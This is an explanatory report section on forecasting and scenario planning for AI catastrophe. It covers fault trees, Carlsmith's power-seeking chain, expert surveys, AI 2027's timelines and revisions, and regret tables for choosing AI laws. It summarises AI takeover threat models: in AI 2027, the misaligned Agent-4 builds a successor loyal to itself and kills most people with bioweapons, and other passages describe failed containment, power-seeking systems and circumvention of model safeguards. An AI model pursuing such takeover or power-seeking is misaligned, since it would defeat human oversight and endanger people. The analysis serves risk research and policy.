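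Rescaling probabilities so that they add up to 100% is a poor way to correct them. Suppose an expert gives four mutually exclusive scenarios probabilities of 50%, 40%, 30% and 30%, a total of 150%. Dividing each by 1.5 brings the total to 100%, but it assumes that the expert exaggerated all four in the same proportion. The expert probably exaggerated the most vivid scenario more than the others.

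### Following a catastrophe step by step

Another way to avoid being swayed by a vivid story is to estimate the probability of each step separately. Engineers have two standard diagrams for this. A *fault tree* starts with the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An *event tree* starts with a first failure and works forwards, branching wherever a safeguard either works or fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the large-scale use of both to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety.

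A fault tree joins events with AND and OR gates. An AND gate requires every event below it to happen, and an OR gate requires at least one. For instance, a pathogen might escape because someone releases it deliberately OR because a laboratory has an accident, but an epidemic follows only if it escapes AND health officials fail to contain it.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, applies fault trees to AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves until they far exceed human intelligence. At the top is an AND gate with six conditions:

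- Such self-improvement is possible.
- Someone builds the first system capable of it.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the system safe goals fail.
- The system doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain. Their tree is still useful, since avoiding any one of its six conditions prevents this kind of catastrophe. They marked where measures such as review boards for risky research could have an effect.

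If each of the six conditions has an 80% chance of holding when the earlier ones do, the catastrophe has about a 26% chance (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26), even though each one is likely.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave his own probabilities for a similar chain of conditions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Each estimate in the table is the probability of that condition if the earlier ones hold, and all of them must hold by 2070.

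| Condition | Carlsmith's estimate | Chance of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
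| This leaves nearly all of humanity permanently without power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The table shows which disagreements matter. Raising both of the 40% estimates to 60% would bring the total to about 12%, while raising the last estimate to 100% would barely change it. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

### Why a chain can come out too low

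The main objection to such chains is that they invite what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". Most people hesitate to give any uncertain step a probability near 100%, so each extra step lowers the overall probability. If an analyst split each of the six 80% steps in two and gave all 12 a probability of 80%, the overall probability would fall from 26% to 7%. To keep it at 26%, each half-step would need a probability of about 89%.

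People also often forget to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had happened, and instead estimate it from today's viewpoint. If containment has failed and so have attempts to give a system safe goals, its developers were probably careless or the problem was very hard, and either would make the later failures more likely. If the first condition has a probability of 80% and each of the other five has a probability of 95% given the earlier ones, the probability of all six is about 62%.

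A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster. Barrett and Baum's tree covers only systems that improve themselves, so it excludes the production web and the engineered pandemic. If two other routes each had an independent 10% chance of causing catastrophe, the overall probability would rise from 26% to 40%. The car experiment suggests that people rarely assign enough probability to routes they aren't shown.

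A chain can also give too high an answer, because analysts can overestimate individual steps, especially if they have just read a persuasive story that contains all of them. A group should therefore estimate the total directly as well as through the chain. If the direct estimate is 40% and the chain gives 26%, the group can look for a missing route, or for a step its members doubt more than they had realised.

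A larger map can show several routes to a bad outcome at once. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (Clarke, Cottier and colleagues, 2022) maps the main hypotheses in the debate about AI risk and how each affects the others. It covers how advanced AI might arrive, whether trained systems might develop goals of their own, and whether alignment research will succeed in time. Two people who disagree about the risk can use the map to find the hypothesis they disagree on. But it mainly maps arguments, and someone would have to estimate the strength of many connections before it could produce a dependable probability.

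### Quantitative models of AI risk

More recent work estimates how much harm a particular AI capability would add. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk from a specific type of attack by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They first make this estimate for attacks with little or no AI, then ask experts how much a system with a given test score would change each quantity.

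Suppose ten groups each make two attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $50 million. That gives one success and $50 million of damage a year. If AI raised the attempts to three per group and the success rate to 10%, there would be three successes a year and the damage would triple. In this model, the higher success rate adds more damage than the extra attempts do, so a defender might concentrate on the hardest steps of the attack.

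Because the real quantities are uncertain, Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value for each quantity and calculates the damage, repeating this thousands of times. This produces a range of possible losses, which regulators can compare with a limit. US aviation regulators already have such a limit. Failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

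The method suits some catastrophes much better than others. Murray and colleagues have tested it mostly on cyberattacks, and they don't claim it works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects. In the running example, those risks include gradual disempowerment and probably the production web. A government that relied only on such numbers might neglect both scenarios because they are hard to quantify.

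Jackson and colleagues draw on a workshop with 22 experts to describe the remaining obstacles to giving scenarios probabilities. One is that most models treat their quantities as independent. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware avoid detection. If each step has a 50% chance of success, both succeed 25% of the time when they are independent, but 50% of the time when the same systems succeed at both. Estimating these connections is a lot of work, because five quantities form ten pairs and ten quantities form 45.

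Many current risk models may give only a lower bound on the total risk, because each covers a small share of the ways things could go wrong. A lower bound can still help a government compare two defences, but it can't justify declaring a system safe, because the model might leave out most of the risk.

Modellers also can't check the results against past events, as insurers do with flood models, because the AI catastrophes in question haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and seeing where they agree. Two models might give very different figures for annual damage but rank the same three defences in the same order, and a government choosing a defence mainly needs the ranking. The agreement is less reassuring if both models left out the same route to catastrophe.

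### Estimates from 272 experts

A panel of experts can help when there is no model. For example, Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study, a type of anonymous survey, in which experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about.

They did this twice, once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The answers are therefore conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one thing if another is true.

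| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts expect ordinary precautions to help considerably and still leave a lot of risk, but their estimates don't show a government which precautions to take. Saeri and colleagues described the second future only briefly, and they acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different policies. The larger reductions also don't show which risks are easiest to reduce, because a risk that starts higher has further to fall.

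The experts' estimates don't give an overall probability of catastrophe. The experts put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more under business as usual. If 18 risks each had a chance of exactly 10% and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they always occurred together, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about combinations of risks, and they warn against concluding that the experts think a catastrophe is likely.

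The individual figures may also be too high. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than other experts and have no record as accurate forecasters. In long-range tournaments, specialists have often given extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best generalist forecasters. Support theory suggests that asking about 24 separate risks makes the total danger seem larger. Forecasting tournaments' estimates for 2030 were only 0.01% to 0.35%, but one tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths instead of one million, so most of the gap could come from the definition.

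### Choosing what to publish

A planner has four main options, each of which supports a different use of the set.

| Option | Example | What a decision-maker can do |
|---|---|---|
| No numbers | "All five scenarios are plausible" | Look for a plan that works acceptably in every scenario |
| Ranges or ranks for classes | "Misuse is more likely than takeover" | Decide which dangers to prepare for first |
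| Conditional probabilities | "The risk is 5% with a licensing scheme and 10% without" | Compare policies |
| Full probabilities | Every class has a figure, and the total is 100% | Calculate expected losses or check a risk against a legal limit |

Leaving out probabilities works well if some affordable plan gives acceptable results in every scenario. Robust decision making is designed to find such a plan, but often none exists. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* argues that scenarios without estimates can't support real trade-offs. For example, a foundation that can afford to prepare for only one of two disasters needs some idea of which is more likely.

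Ranges and ranks require less precision from experts than exact probabilities do. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, places dangers as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact. A rank can also be enough to settle a decision without agreement on an exact probability. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) describes a case in which one policy is better than another whenever the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide is more likely to be above 3.5°C than below it.

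Conditional probabilities suit a government that is using the scenarios to choose its own policy, because nobody has to predict what it will choose. Dessai and Hulme saw considerable scope for combining them with scenarios. One difficulty is that worlds with an AI treaty may be safer partly because states that sign one probably trust one another more than states that don't. A government should therefore ask how signing would change the risk, and describe the rest of the world the same way in the estimates with and without its signature.

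Full probabilities allow the most precise calculations but are the easiest to trust too much. They make sense for frequent harms with good records, such as some kinds of cybercrime. Nobody can check such probabilities for a whole set of AI catastrophes, and readers will probably remember the figures and forget how the experts arrived at them.

Lempert and colleagues recommend starting with the decision and asking how likely a future would have to be to change it. Suppose a foundation can fund either safety testing or emergency response plans. It estimates that testing would lower the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points if capabilities rise gradually, but not at all if they rise sharply. Emergency plans would lower it by one point in the gradual case and five in the sharp one. Testing is then the better choice if the chance of a sharp rise is below two in seven, or about 29%.

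The foundation can now ask experts whether the chance of a sharp gain is above or below 29%, which is much easier than giving an exact figure. If nearly all of them put it under 15%, further argument about the number won't affect the grant. If their answers range from 10% to 60%, the foundation could split its money between the two projects or pay for research into how suddenly capabilities are likely to rise.

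## Adding numbers and dates, and revising them

A planner who leaves out probabilities may still want figures inside each scenario. A labour ministry can budget more easily for "half of firms use AI by 2030" than for "AI spreads quickly". Figures also let people check a storyline against events. They usually find mistakes when they do, so a scenario set with figures needs regular revision.

### From a storyline to a marker run

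Climate researchers put numbers on storylines with integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy, land use and climate together. Demographers and economists first supply figures for population and economic growth. Modellers then turn the rest of the storyline into settings, so that "rapid technological change" becomes, for example, a yearly fall in the cost of solar panels. The model calculates how much energy people use, which fuels supply it and what emissions result.

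Two teams can start from the same storyline and project quite different emissions. Several teams therefore model each storyline, and researchers choose one run as the *marker*, the version most people will use. Keywan Riahi and colleagues used six models to produce the numbers for the SSPs that they published in 2017. Comparing a marker with the other runs of its storyline shows how much a figure depends on the choice of model.

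Like the RCPs, the five SSP markers each came from a different model, so it is safer to compare the storylines within one model first.

For the newest climate scenarios, Van Vuuren and colleagues chose markers that accurately represented each scenario's description, and discussed the choice with likely users. A marker therefore illustrates its scenario well but is not the most probable version of it. The modellers also adjusted the scenarios' emissions to match the historical record for 2023, so that they all start from the same level.

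AI researchers have no comparable family of models, but they could ask two or three groups to put numbers on the same storyline independently. If one group estimates that the production web would take over in four years and another estimates 40, the storyline is too vague about speed, a problem that a single set of figures would not have revealed.

### How the International Energy Agency underestimated solar power

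The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy countries, publishes energy scenarios every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. For well over a decade, its main scenarios included far too little solar power. Metayer, Breyer and Fell reviewed the record in 2015, and The Economist did so in 2024. The table also includes a projection by Greenpeace, which many people thought wildly optimistic.

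| Projection | Solar capacity | When the world reached it |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2009 | 244 gigawatts in 2030 | 2016 |
| IEA, 2010 | 180 gigawatts in 2024 | January 2015 |
| Greenpeace, 2009 | 921 gigawatts in 2030 | 2022 |

The world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2009 and about 1,419 by the end of 2023. Successive editions of the *Outlook* projected that yearly installations would stay roughly at their latest level for years. Installations rose instead, so each new edition started from a higher level and again projected little change.

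The IEA replied that its scenarios are not forecasts. Its analyst Brent Wanner argued in 2019 that the main scenario shows where governments' existing and announced policies would lead, and that governments had kept strengthening those policies. This is a fair defence of any one edition but a poor one of a long run of errors in the same direction, because after a few years the IEA could see that governments kept adding policies. Solar panels also got cheaper faster than the modellers assumed. Rerunning an old model with the policies governments later adopted would separate the two causes, because any remaining shortfall in solar would come from the model.

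The IEA still publishes its scenarios yearly and calls none of them a forecast. In 2025 it brought back a Current Policies Scenario, limited to measures already in force, alongside a Stated Policies Scenario that adds measures governments have proposed. Readers can now see how much the results depend on which policies the IEA counts. The old habit may persist, though, since yearly solar installations in the Current Policies Scenario stay near their 2024 level until 2035.

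Planners would be wrong to always assume faster change. In 2002, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey reviewed forecasts made between 1950 and 1980 of US energy use in 2000. Most were too high. The forecasters hadn't foreseen how much more efficiently Americans would use energy after the oil embargoes of the 1970s, and they gave ranges that were too narrow. Craig and his co-authors still thought such work could be useful, because a forecast can succeed by showing people the consequences of not acting, and if they then act, it will look wrong afterwards.

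### AI 2027 and the models behind its dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed dated scenario about AI. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. Unlike GO-Science or the Centre for Future Generations, the group was trying to predict what would happen.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. A Chinese rival steals one of its models early in 2027. By March OpenBrain's systems are better than the best human programmers, and by autumn they surpass the best AI researchers. Staff then find evidence that the newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

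In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because China is close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, people come to depend on it, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and the company builds systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, and a small group controls superintelligent AI. The story is the same up to the committee's decision, so the two endings are useful for thinking about that decision but cover few other dangers.

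In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another of the writers, accepts that so much detail makes the story less likely but values the specific hypotheses it produces.

The dates came from several models. One extended the trend in *time horizons* measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Time horizons measure the length of software tasks in the same way as the OECD's trajectories. Another model started from the date when AI would master a set of AI-research tasks and added time for everything those tasks leave out. A third covered the progress from superhuman programmer to superintelligence. It estimated how long humans alone would need for each step and divided that time by the speed-up from AI. For example, a four-year step would take six months if AI made research eight times as fast.

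The main technical criticism came in June 2025 from a physicist who writes as titotal. In one version of the time-horizon model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes five months, ten doublings take 33 months, twenty take 44, and no number of doublings can take more than 50. Suppose ten doublings were enough to reach the goal. Starting with a time horizon a thousand times shorter would require about ten more, but would delay the date by only 11 months, compared with 50 months if doublings were steady. The date in such a model depends mostly on the assumed acceleration and hardly at all on what AI can do now, and titotal thought the evidence for the acceleration was thin.

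Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model. He still expected time horizons to grow faster than exponentially, partly because an AI system that can manage a one-year project may need few new skills for a ten-year one. He hadn't relied on the model alone. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he assumed the model contained mistakes nobody had found.

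The title *AI 2027* also caused a misunderstanding. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year when they published, but that their medians were later. They had thought it more likely than not that the events would come after the dates in the story, which few readers would guess from the title.

### Three revisions in a year

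The group replaced its models in December 2025 and began forecasting an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast for it changed a lot within a few months (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026; Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

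| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 |

His co-authors used the same model in August and gave January 2029 and January 2030. Lifland's 10th to 90th percentile range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

By then the group thought time horizons were a weak basis for a date, since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It preferred to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the current speed at 2 times normal, a gain of 1. He assumed that the gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to 20 times normal speed, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. But he treated 1.04 times normal as roughly the lowest believable current speed, and the same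 calculation from there gives spring 2030.

Two other methods, one of them based on company revenue, gave similar dates, which the group found encouraging. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused some 80% of the acceleration. The group took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Its most aggressive forecast in August had put the chance of a speedup at least that large by November at less than 4%. All the authors now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers, a more demanding milestone than the automated coder, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

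So the agreement between the three methods in August was weak evidence. The November forecast has a weakness too, since it relies heavily on one report, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

Outside forecasters didn't settle the matter. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on AI 2027's original timelines, had expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. AI 2027 moved towards this slower forecast during 2025, then moved back in early 2026.

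### How the predictions stand

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scored the predictions for the story's first months. The last row of the table comes from the August update.

| | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
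| Leader's margin over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China brings its AI projects together | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |

The group estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the story's speed, and used this to revise the dates. The story's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% speed, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start of the takeoff to late 2027.

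The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. In August the group put the pace at 70–90%, but it had dropped some of the old predictions, including the coding scores from mid-2025, so the rise alone doesn't show that progress had sped up.

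The speed-up that AI gives to research on AI software scored only 17%. According to a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of where the speed-up started. Suppose a story has the speed-up rising from 30% to 60% over a year, but it actually rises from 10% to 35%. The actual gain of 25 points is nearly as large as the predicted 30, but 35% is only a sixth of the way from 30% to 60%.

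By November the group put AI's contribution to the pace of progress five months *ahead* of the story. The technical side of AI 2027 has therefore held up well, and actual revenue is also ahead of the story's, but the politics has held up less well. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* counts the chapter "China Wakes Up" as a miss, and the close race between American companies doesn't fit a story built around one leading company. Scoring the pace can't capture these errors, because it rests on the assumption that events will happen in the order given, only sooner or later. It is too early to score either ending.

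Being somewhat too fast on some measures in 2025 was not an unusually bad result compared with other people's forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which respondents expected 88% on the same coding test by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81%. They also expected only about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most.

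Kokotajlo had done this before, in August 2021, when he published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story that stopped short of superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit it with anticipating models that reason step by step, the use of more computing power to get better answers, American limits on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million, all more than a year before ChatGPT. They also say it got many things wrong. It probably overstated the effects of propaganda. In the story, AI-driven persuasion and censorship divide the internet into hostile camps, but the real effects have been milder.

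The list is impressive, but it covers only the hits, and a reader can't judge the story's accuracy without also knowing how many claims it made. People took an interest in the story in 2025 because it had done well, and they don't check forgotten stories from 2021 in the same way.

### A lighter set of numbers

The Centre for Future Generations used far fewer figures. It gave each scenario a growth rate for the largest training run and a path for scores on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI-research skills. A score of 1 matches a strong reference solution.

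| Scenario group | First growth rate | Yearly slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 times a year | 0.7 |
| Big AI | 3 | 0.8 |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 | 0.85 |
| Arms Race | 3.25 | 0.875 |
| Take-off | 3.5 | 0.9 |

The slowdown factors matter more than the growth rates, which look close together. If each year's growth is the previous year's multiplied by the factor, the largest run grows about 31-fold in three years in Take-off and about fivefold in Plateau. Without the factors, it would grow 43-fold and 16-fold. The main reasons given for the slowdown are limits on electricity, chips and data.

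Every scenario starts from the best RE-Bench score in 2024, which was 0.75. Scores then rise by 0.05 to 0.1 a year where progress is gradual and by 0.2 to 0.25 where it is fast. Events in the stories change these trends, so a war over Taiwan slows the growth of computing power and a major AI incident stalls the scores.

The Centre calls its interpretation of the scores "demonstrative only" and tells readers to compare the paths instead of relying on single figures. Its numbers took less work than those in AI 2027 and are harder to mistake for predictions. But the numbers come from the stories, so readers can't use them to test the stories. If a storyline has an implausibly fast takeoff, its RE-Bench scores will also rise too fast.

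A scenario set that relies on one benchmark is also fragile. The Centre expected RE-Bench to stop being informative at a score of about 1.7, and METR's time horizons are running into a similar limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a January guess that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, the estimate for a new model was already about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the test had too few tasks that were hard enough for the model. A set that uses a benchmark should name a replacement for it in advance.

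### How sets go out of date

Climate scenarios become outdated partly because so many groups have to work on them in turn. Van Vuuren and colleagues report that in CMIP6, the previous round of climate modelling, about five years passed between the emissions data and the final climate runs, from 2015 to 2020. The first five years of projections therefore covered years that had already passed by the time anyone could use the results, and studies of floods or harvests could only start afterwards. The new round is somewhat faster. Its designers first met in June 2023, modellers began work on the emissions in September 2024, and the first climate runs were due in spring 2026.

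AI scenario sets take months to write and review, and AI can change before they are finished. The Centre for Future Generations held its structured sessions with experts in November 2024. Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that narrowed the American lead. The team added an ending in which developers are spread more widely around the world, but had no time for another structured round of comments on it. The team thinks even a month or two can substantially change the expected course of AI.

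The UK's first set lasted longer, but not until 2030. GO-Science replaced it in June 2026 because AI had become far more capable, more people were using it, and relations between governments had changed. The time horizon of the best models had risen from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase.

The annex that matches the new scenarios to their predecessors also lists what changed in each one, which few scenario projects do. Some changes respond to events. For example, "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn" because AI now seems unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Other changes correct the original reasoning. In the scenario where AI replaces large numbers of workers, the adoption score rose from 3 to 5 because firms could hardly shed so many jobs without using AI widely, which was just as true in 2023. The annex doesn't separate the two kinds of change,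 so a reader can't easily tell how much of the old set became outdated and how much was wrong from the start.

The scores are hard to compare across versions because GO-Science measures each scale from the present. "Open Frontier" has a capability score of 1, and its predecessor had 3, but a 1 now means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The lower score could well describe the more capable AI. There is also a small inconsistency in the access score for "Slow Burn", which is 2 in the annex and 3 in the scenario itself.

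GO-Science's new set describes what AI can do compared with people in 2030 rather than tracking individual models that will soon be obsolete, which should help the set last.

### Version dates, reviews and a record of misses

Every set should carry two dates, one for publication and one for the latest evidence it uses, because they can be far apart. GO-Science built its first set in 2023, and the annex dates the report both to January 2024 and to April 2025. A civil servant reading it in 2025 needed to know that the thinking was two years old.

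The planner should also fix the review dates in advance. Teams that revise only after striking news tend to revise in the direction of the news, and they won't revise after a quiet year that ought to slow a scenario down. For AI, a yearly review is probably too slow. The International AI Safety Report is a yearly assessment by a large group of experts, and *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, their article in Transformer, says the report can't keep up. The AI Futures Project aims for an update every three months, although other work delayed its second update of 2026 until August.

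Reviewing the scenarios twice a year seems a reasonable compromise for a small team. Most reviews can be short and cover only numbers and dates. Changing a variable or replacing a scenario should wait for a fuller review every year or two, since users can't compare their results if the set keeps changing. Old versions should stay online.

A record of misses needs a line for each claim, with the version it came from, what happened, why the claim was wrong and what the planner changed. For AI 2027, one line would compare the leading developer's 3 to 9 month lead in the story with its lead of 0 to 2 months in early 2026. Rivals might have copied methods faster than expected, so the planner would rewrite the takeover with several developers.

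The hits belong in the record too, because nobody can work out a hit rate without them. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. It publishes both figures, along with its reasons for each verdict. Forecasters did most of the grading described in this section themselves, and someone outside the team would be a better judge of the doubtful cases.

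### What to score when nobody claimed to forecast

Designers who don't assign probabilities to their scenarios haven't said which one will happen, so it doesn't count against them if one doesn't, but they have still committed themselves to many claims.

Designers who put numbers in their scenarios commit themselves to a range. In the Centre for Future Generations' set, computing power for the largest training run initially grows between 2.5 and 3.5 times a year. If the real figure were 1.5 or 5, all the scenarios would have missed it. Designers could avoid such misses by making every range very wide, so a reviewer should also check whether the range was narrow enough to be useful, perhaps by comparing it with a crude alternative such as extending last year's trend.

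Evidence can also count against something that every scenario has in common. In both of GO-Science's slower scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, and in the other three it continues or accelerates. A stall in 2027 would therefore count against the whole set, although GO-Science never predicted that progress would continue through that year.

Causal claims can be scored too. GO-Science expects that poor security will sometimes push governments to cooperate. If serious AI incidents keep happening and governments respond by blaming one another, that causal link needs revising in every scenario that uses it, whichever scenario the world most resembles. The IEA's defence, that certain policies would lead to a certain amount of solar power, was also a causal claim, and it can be tested once the policies are known.

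After several editions, a reviewer can also check whether the errors keep running in the same direction. The IEA's solar scenarios were never meant as forecasts, so one low figure proves little, but ten in a row should have led the agency to change its method. The same would apply to a set of AI scenarios if the slowest one had to be made faster at every review.

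## Using the set to test decisions

To test a decision, a planner lists the options, judges how each would turn out in every scenario, and looks for one that does acceptably well in all of them. The planner then picks warning signs, which are observable events that would justify switching to another option. Robust decision making does this with thousands of simulated futures, but a working group with four or five written scenarios can do it in a table.

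### Three laws in four scenarios

Suppose a government can pass only one of three AI laws this year. The first would make developers report serious incidents, the second would limit the size of training runs, and the third would make developers protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. The government tests the laws against four stories from the running example. None of these stories already has binding limits, so the government can use them to test the law that would impose one.

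The scores below are illustrative. They run from 0, where the law changes nothing, to 10, where it prevents the catastrophe.

| Law | Single-system takeover | Influence-seeking systems | Gradual disempowerment | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Limit on training runs | 7 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Weight security | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |

Reporting works best when trouble builds gradually, because early failures give regulators something to act on. A limit slows the arrival of systems that could take over, but it leaves in place existing models that could help someone make a pathogen. Security scores 8 for the pandemic, assuming the attackers steal a model and remove its safeguards.

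Expert surveys can help with the scoring. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures. Incident reporting and the sharing of security information ranked highest, with 70% to 91% of experts agreeing that they work, depending on the risk. But those percentages show how many experts think a measure works, not how much harm it would prevent, so the government can't copy them into the table.

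The next step is to calculate each law's *regret*, the gap between its score and the best score in the same scenario. In the engineered pandemic, the best score is 8 and the limit scores 2, so the limit has a regret of 6.

| Law | Single-system takeover | Influence-seeking systems | Gradual disempowerment | Engineered pandemic | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
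| Limit on training runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Weight security | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

A government that wants to keep its largest regret as small as possible should choose incident reporting, even though it isn't the best law in any of the four scenarios. A government that goes by the average score should choose the limit, which averages 5 against 4.25 for reporting. Averaging treats the four scenarios as equally likely, which nobody has shown. Minimising the largest regret requires no probabilities, but the choice can depend on a single scenario. Here it depends on the pandemic, without which the limit would have no regret.

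Another weakness of the regret rule is that a third option's score can change how it ranks the other two. Suppose the attackers trick the public version of a model into helping them, rather than stealing the model. Weight security would then be nearly useless against the pandemic, and its score there might fall from 8 to 1. The best score in that column would become reporting's 5, so the limit's largest regret would drop from 6 to 3. The limit would then rank above reporting, even though neither law's own scores had changed. A planner who uses regret should therefore check whether the answer depends on a third option's score.

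The government may also be able to pass a second law next year. If a pair of laws scores as well in each scenario as the better of its two laws, the limit and weight security together score 7, 7, 4 and 8, the best available score in every scenario. Reporting, the cautious choice for a single law, isn't in the best pair. A government that expects another chance soon should test pairs from the start.

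All four scenarios end badly, which makes restrictive laws look better than they are. A fifth, in which AI causes no catastrophe, would show the laws' drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues list several drawbacks of premature or badly designed regulation, including compliance costs that favour large companies and research that never gets done. They also warn that people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a catastrophic risk. With the fifth scenario in the table, the limit's regret would almost certainly be above zero.

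Some options hardly depend on the scenario. Whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments build technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and ways to track what those systems can do. Other policies make sense only on a particular timeline, and a government that adopts such a policy should write down the timeline it assumes.

### Warning signs that would change the choice

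If the government passes the reporting law first, it should decide in advance what evidence would persuade it to add a limit on training runs. Rising benchmark scores would be weak evidence, because they would occur in all four scenarios. One developer pulling a year ahead of its rivals would be stronger evidence, because it points towards single-system takeover.

A sign also has to come early enough to act on. If a limit takes 18 months to pass and the sign appears six months before the danger, the government will act a year too late. The government could look for an earlier sign, but earlier signs are usually less reliable. Drafting the law in advance may be better, since it shortens the delay whichever sign appears.

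Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers for reassessing plans that assume slow progress. One is AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks without human help. The other is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Both need sharper definitions. The first doesn't specify a success rate, and a system that completes such projects half the time would arrive well before one that nearly always succeeds. The second depends on data that only the developers have. Even a reliable figure would be hard to interpret because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field may need more automation just to keep progress at its current pace.

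They are wary of "trip wires" that would automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to set in advance, people dispute their meaning once AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They conclude that indicators should guide regular assessment without committing anyone to a particular response.

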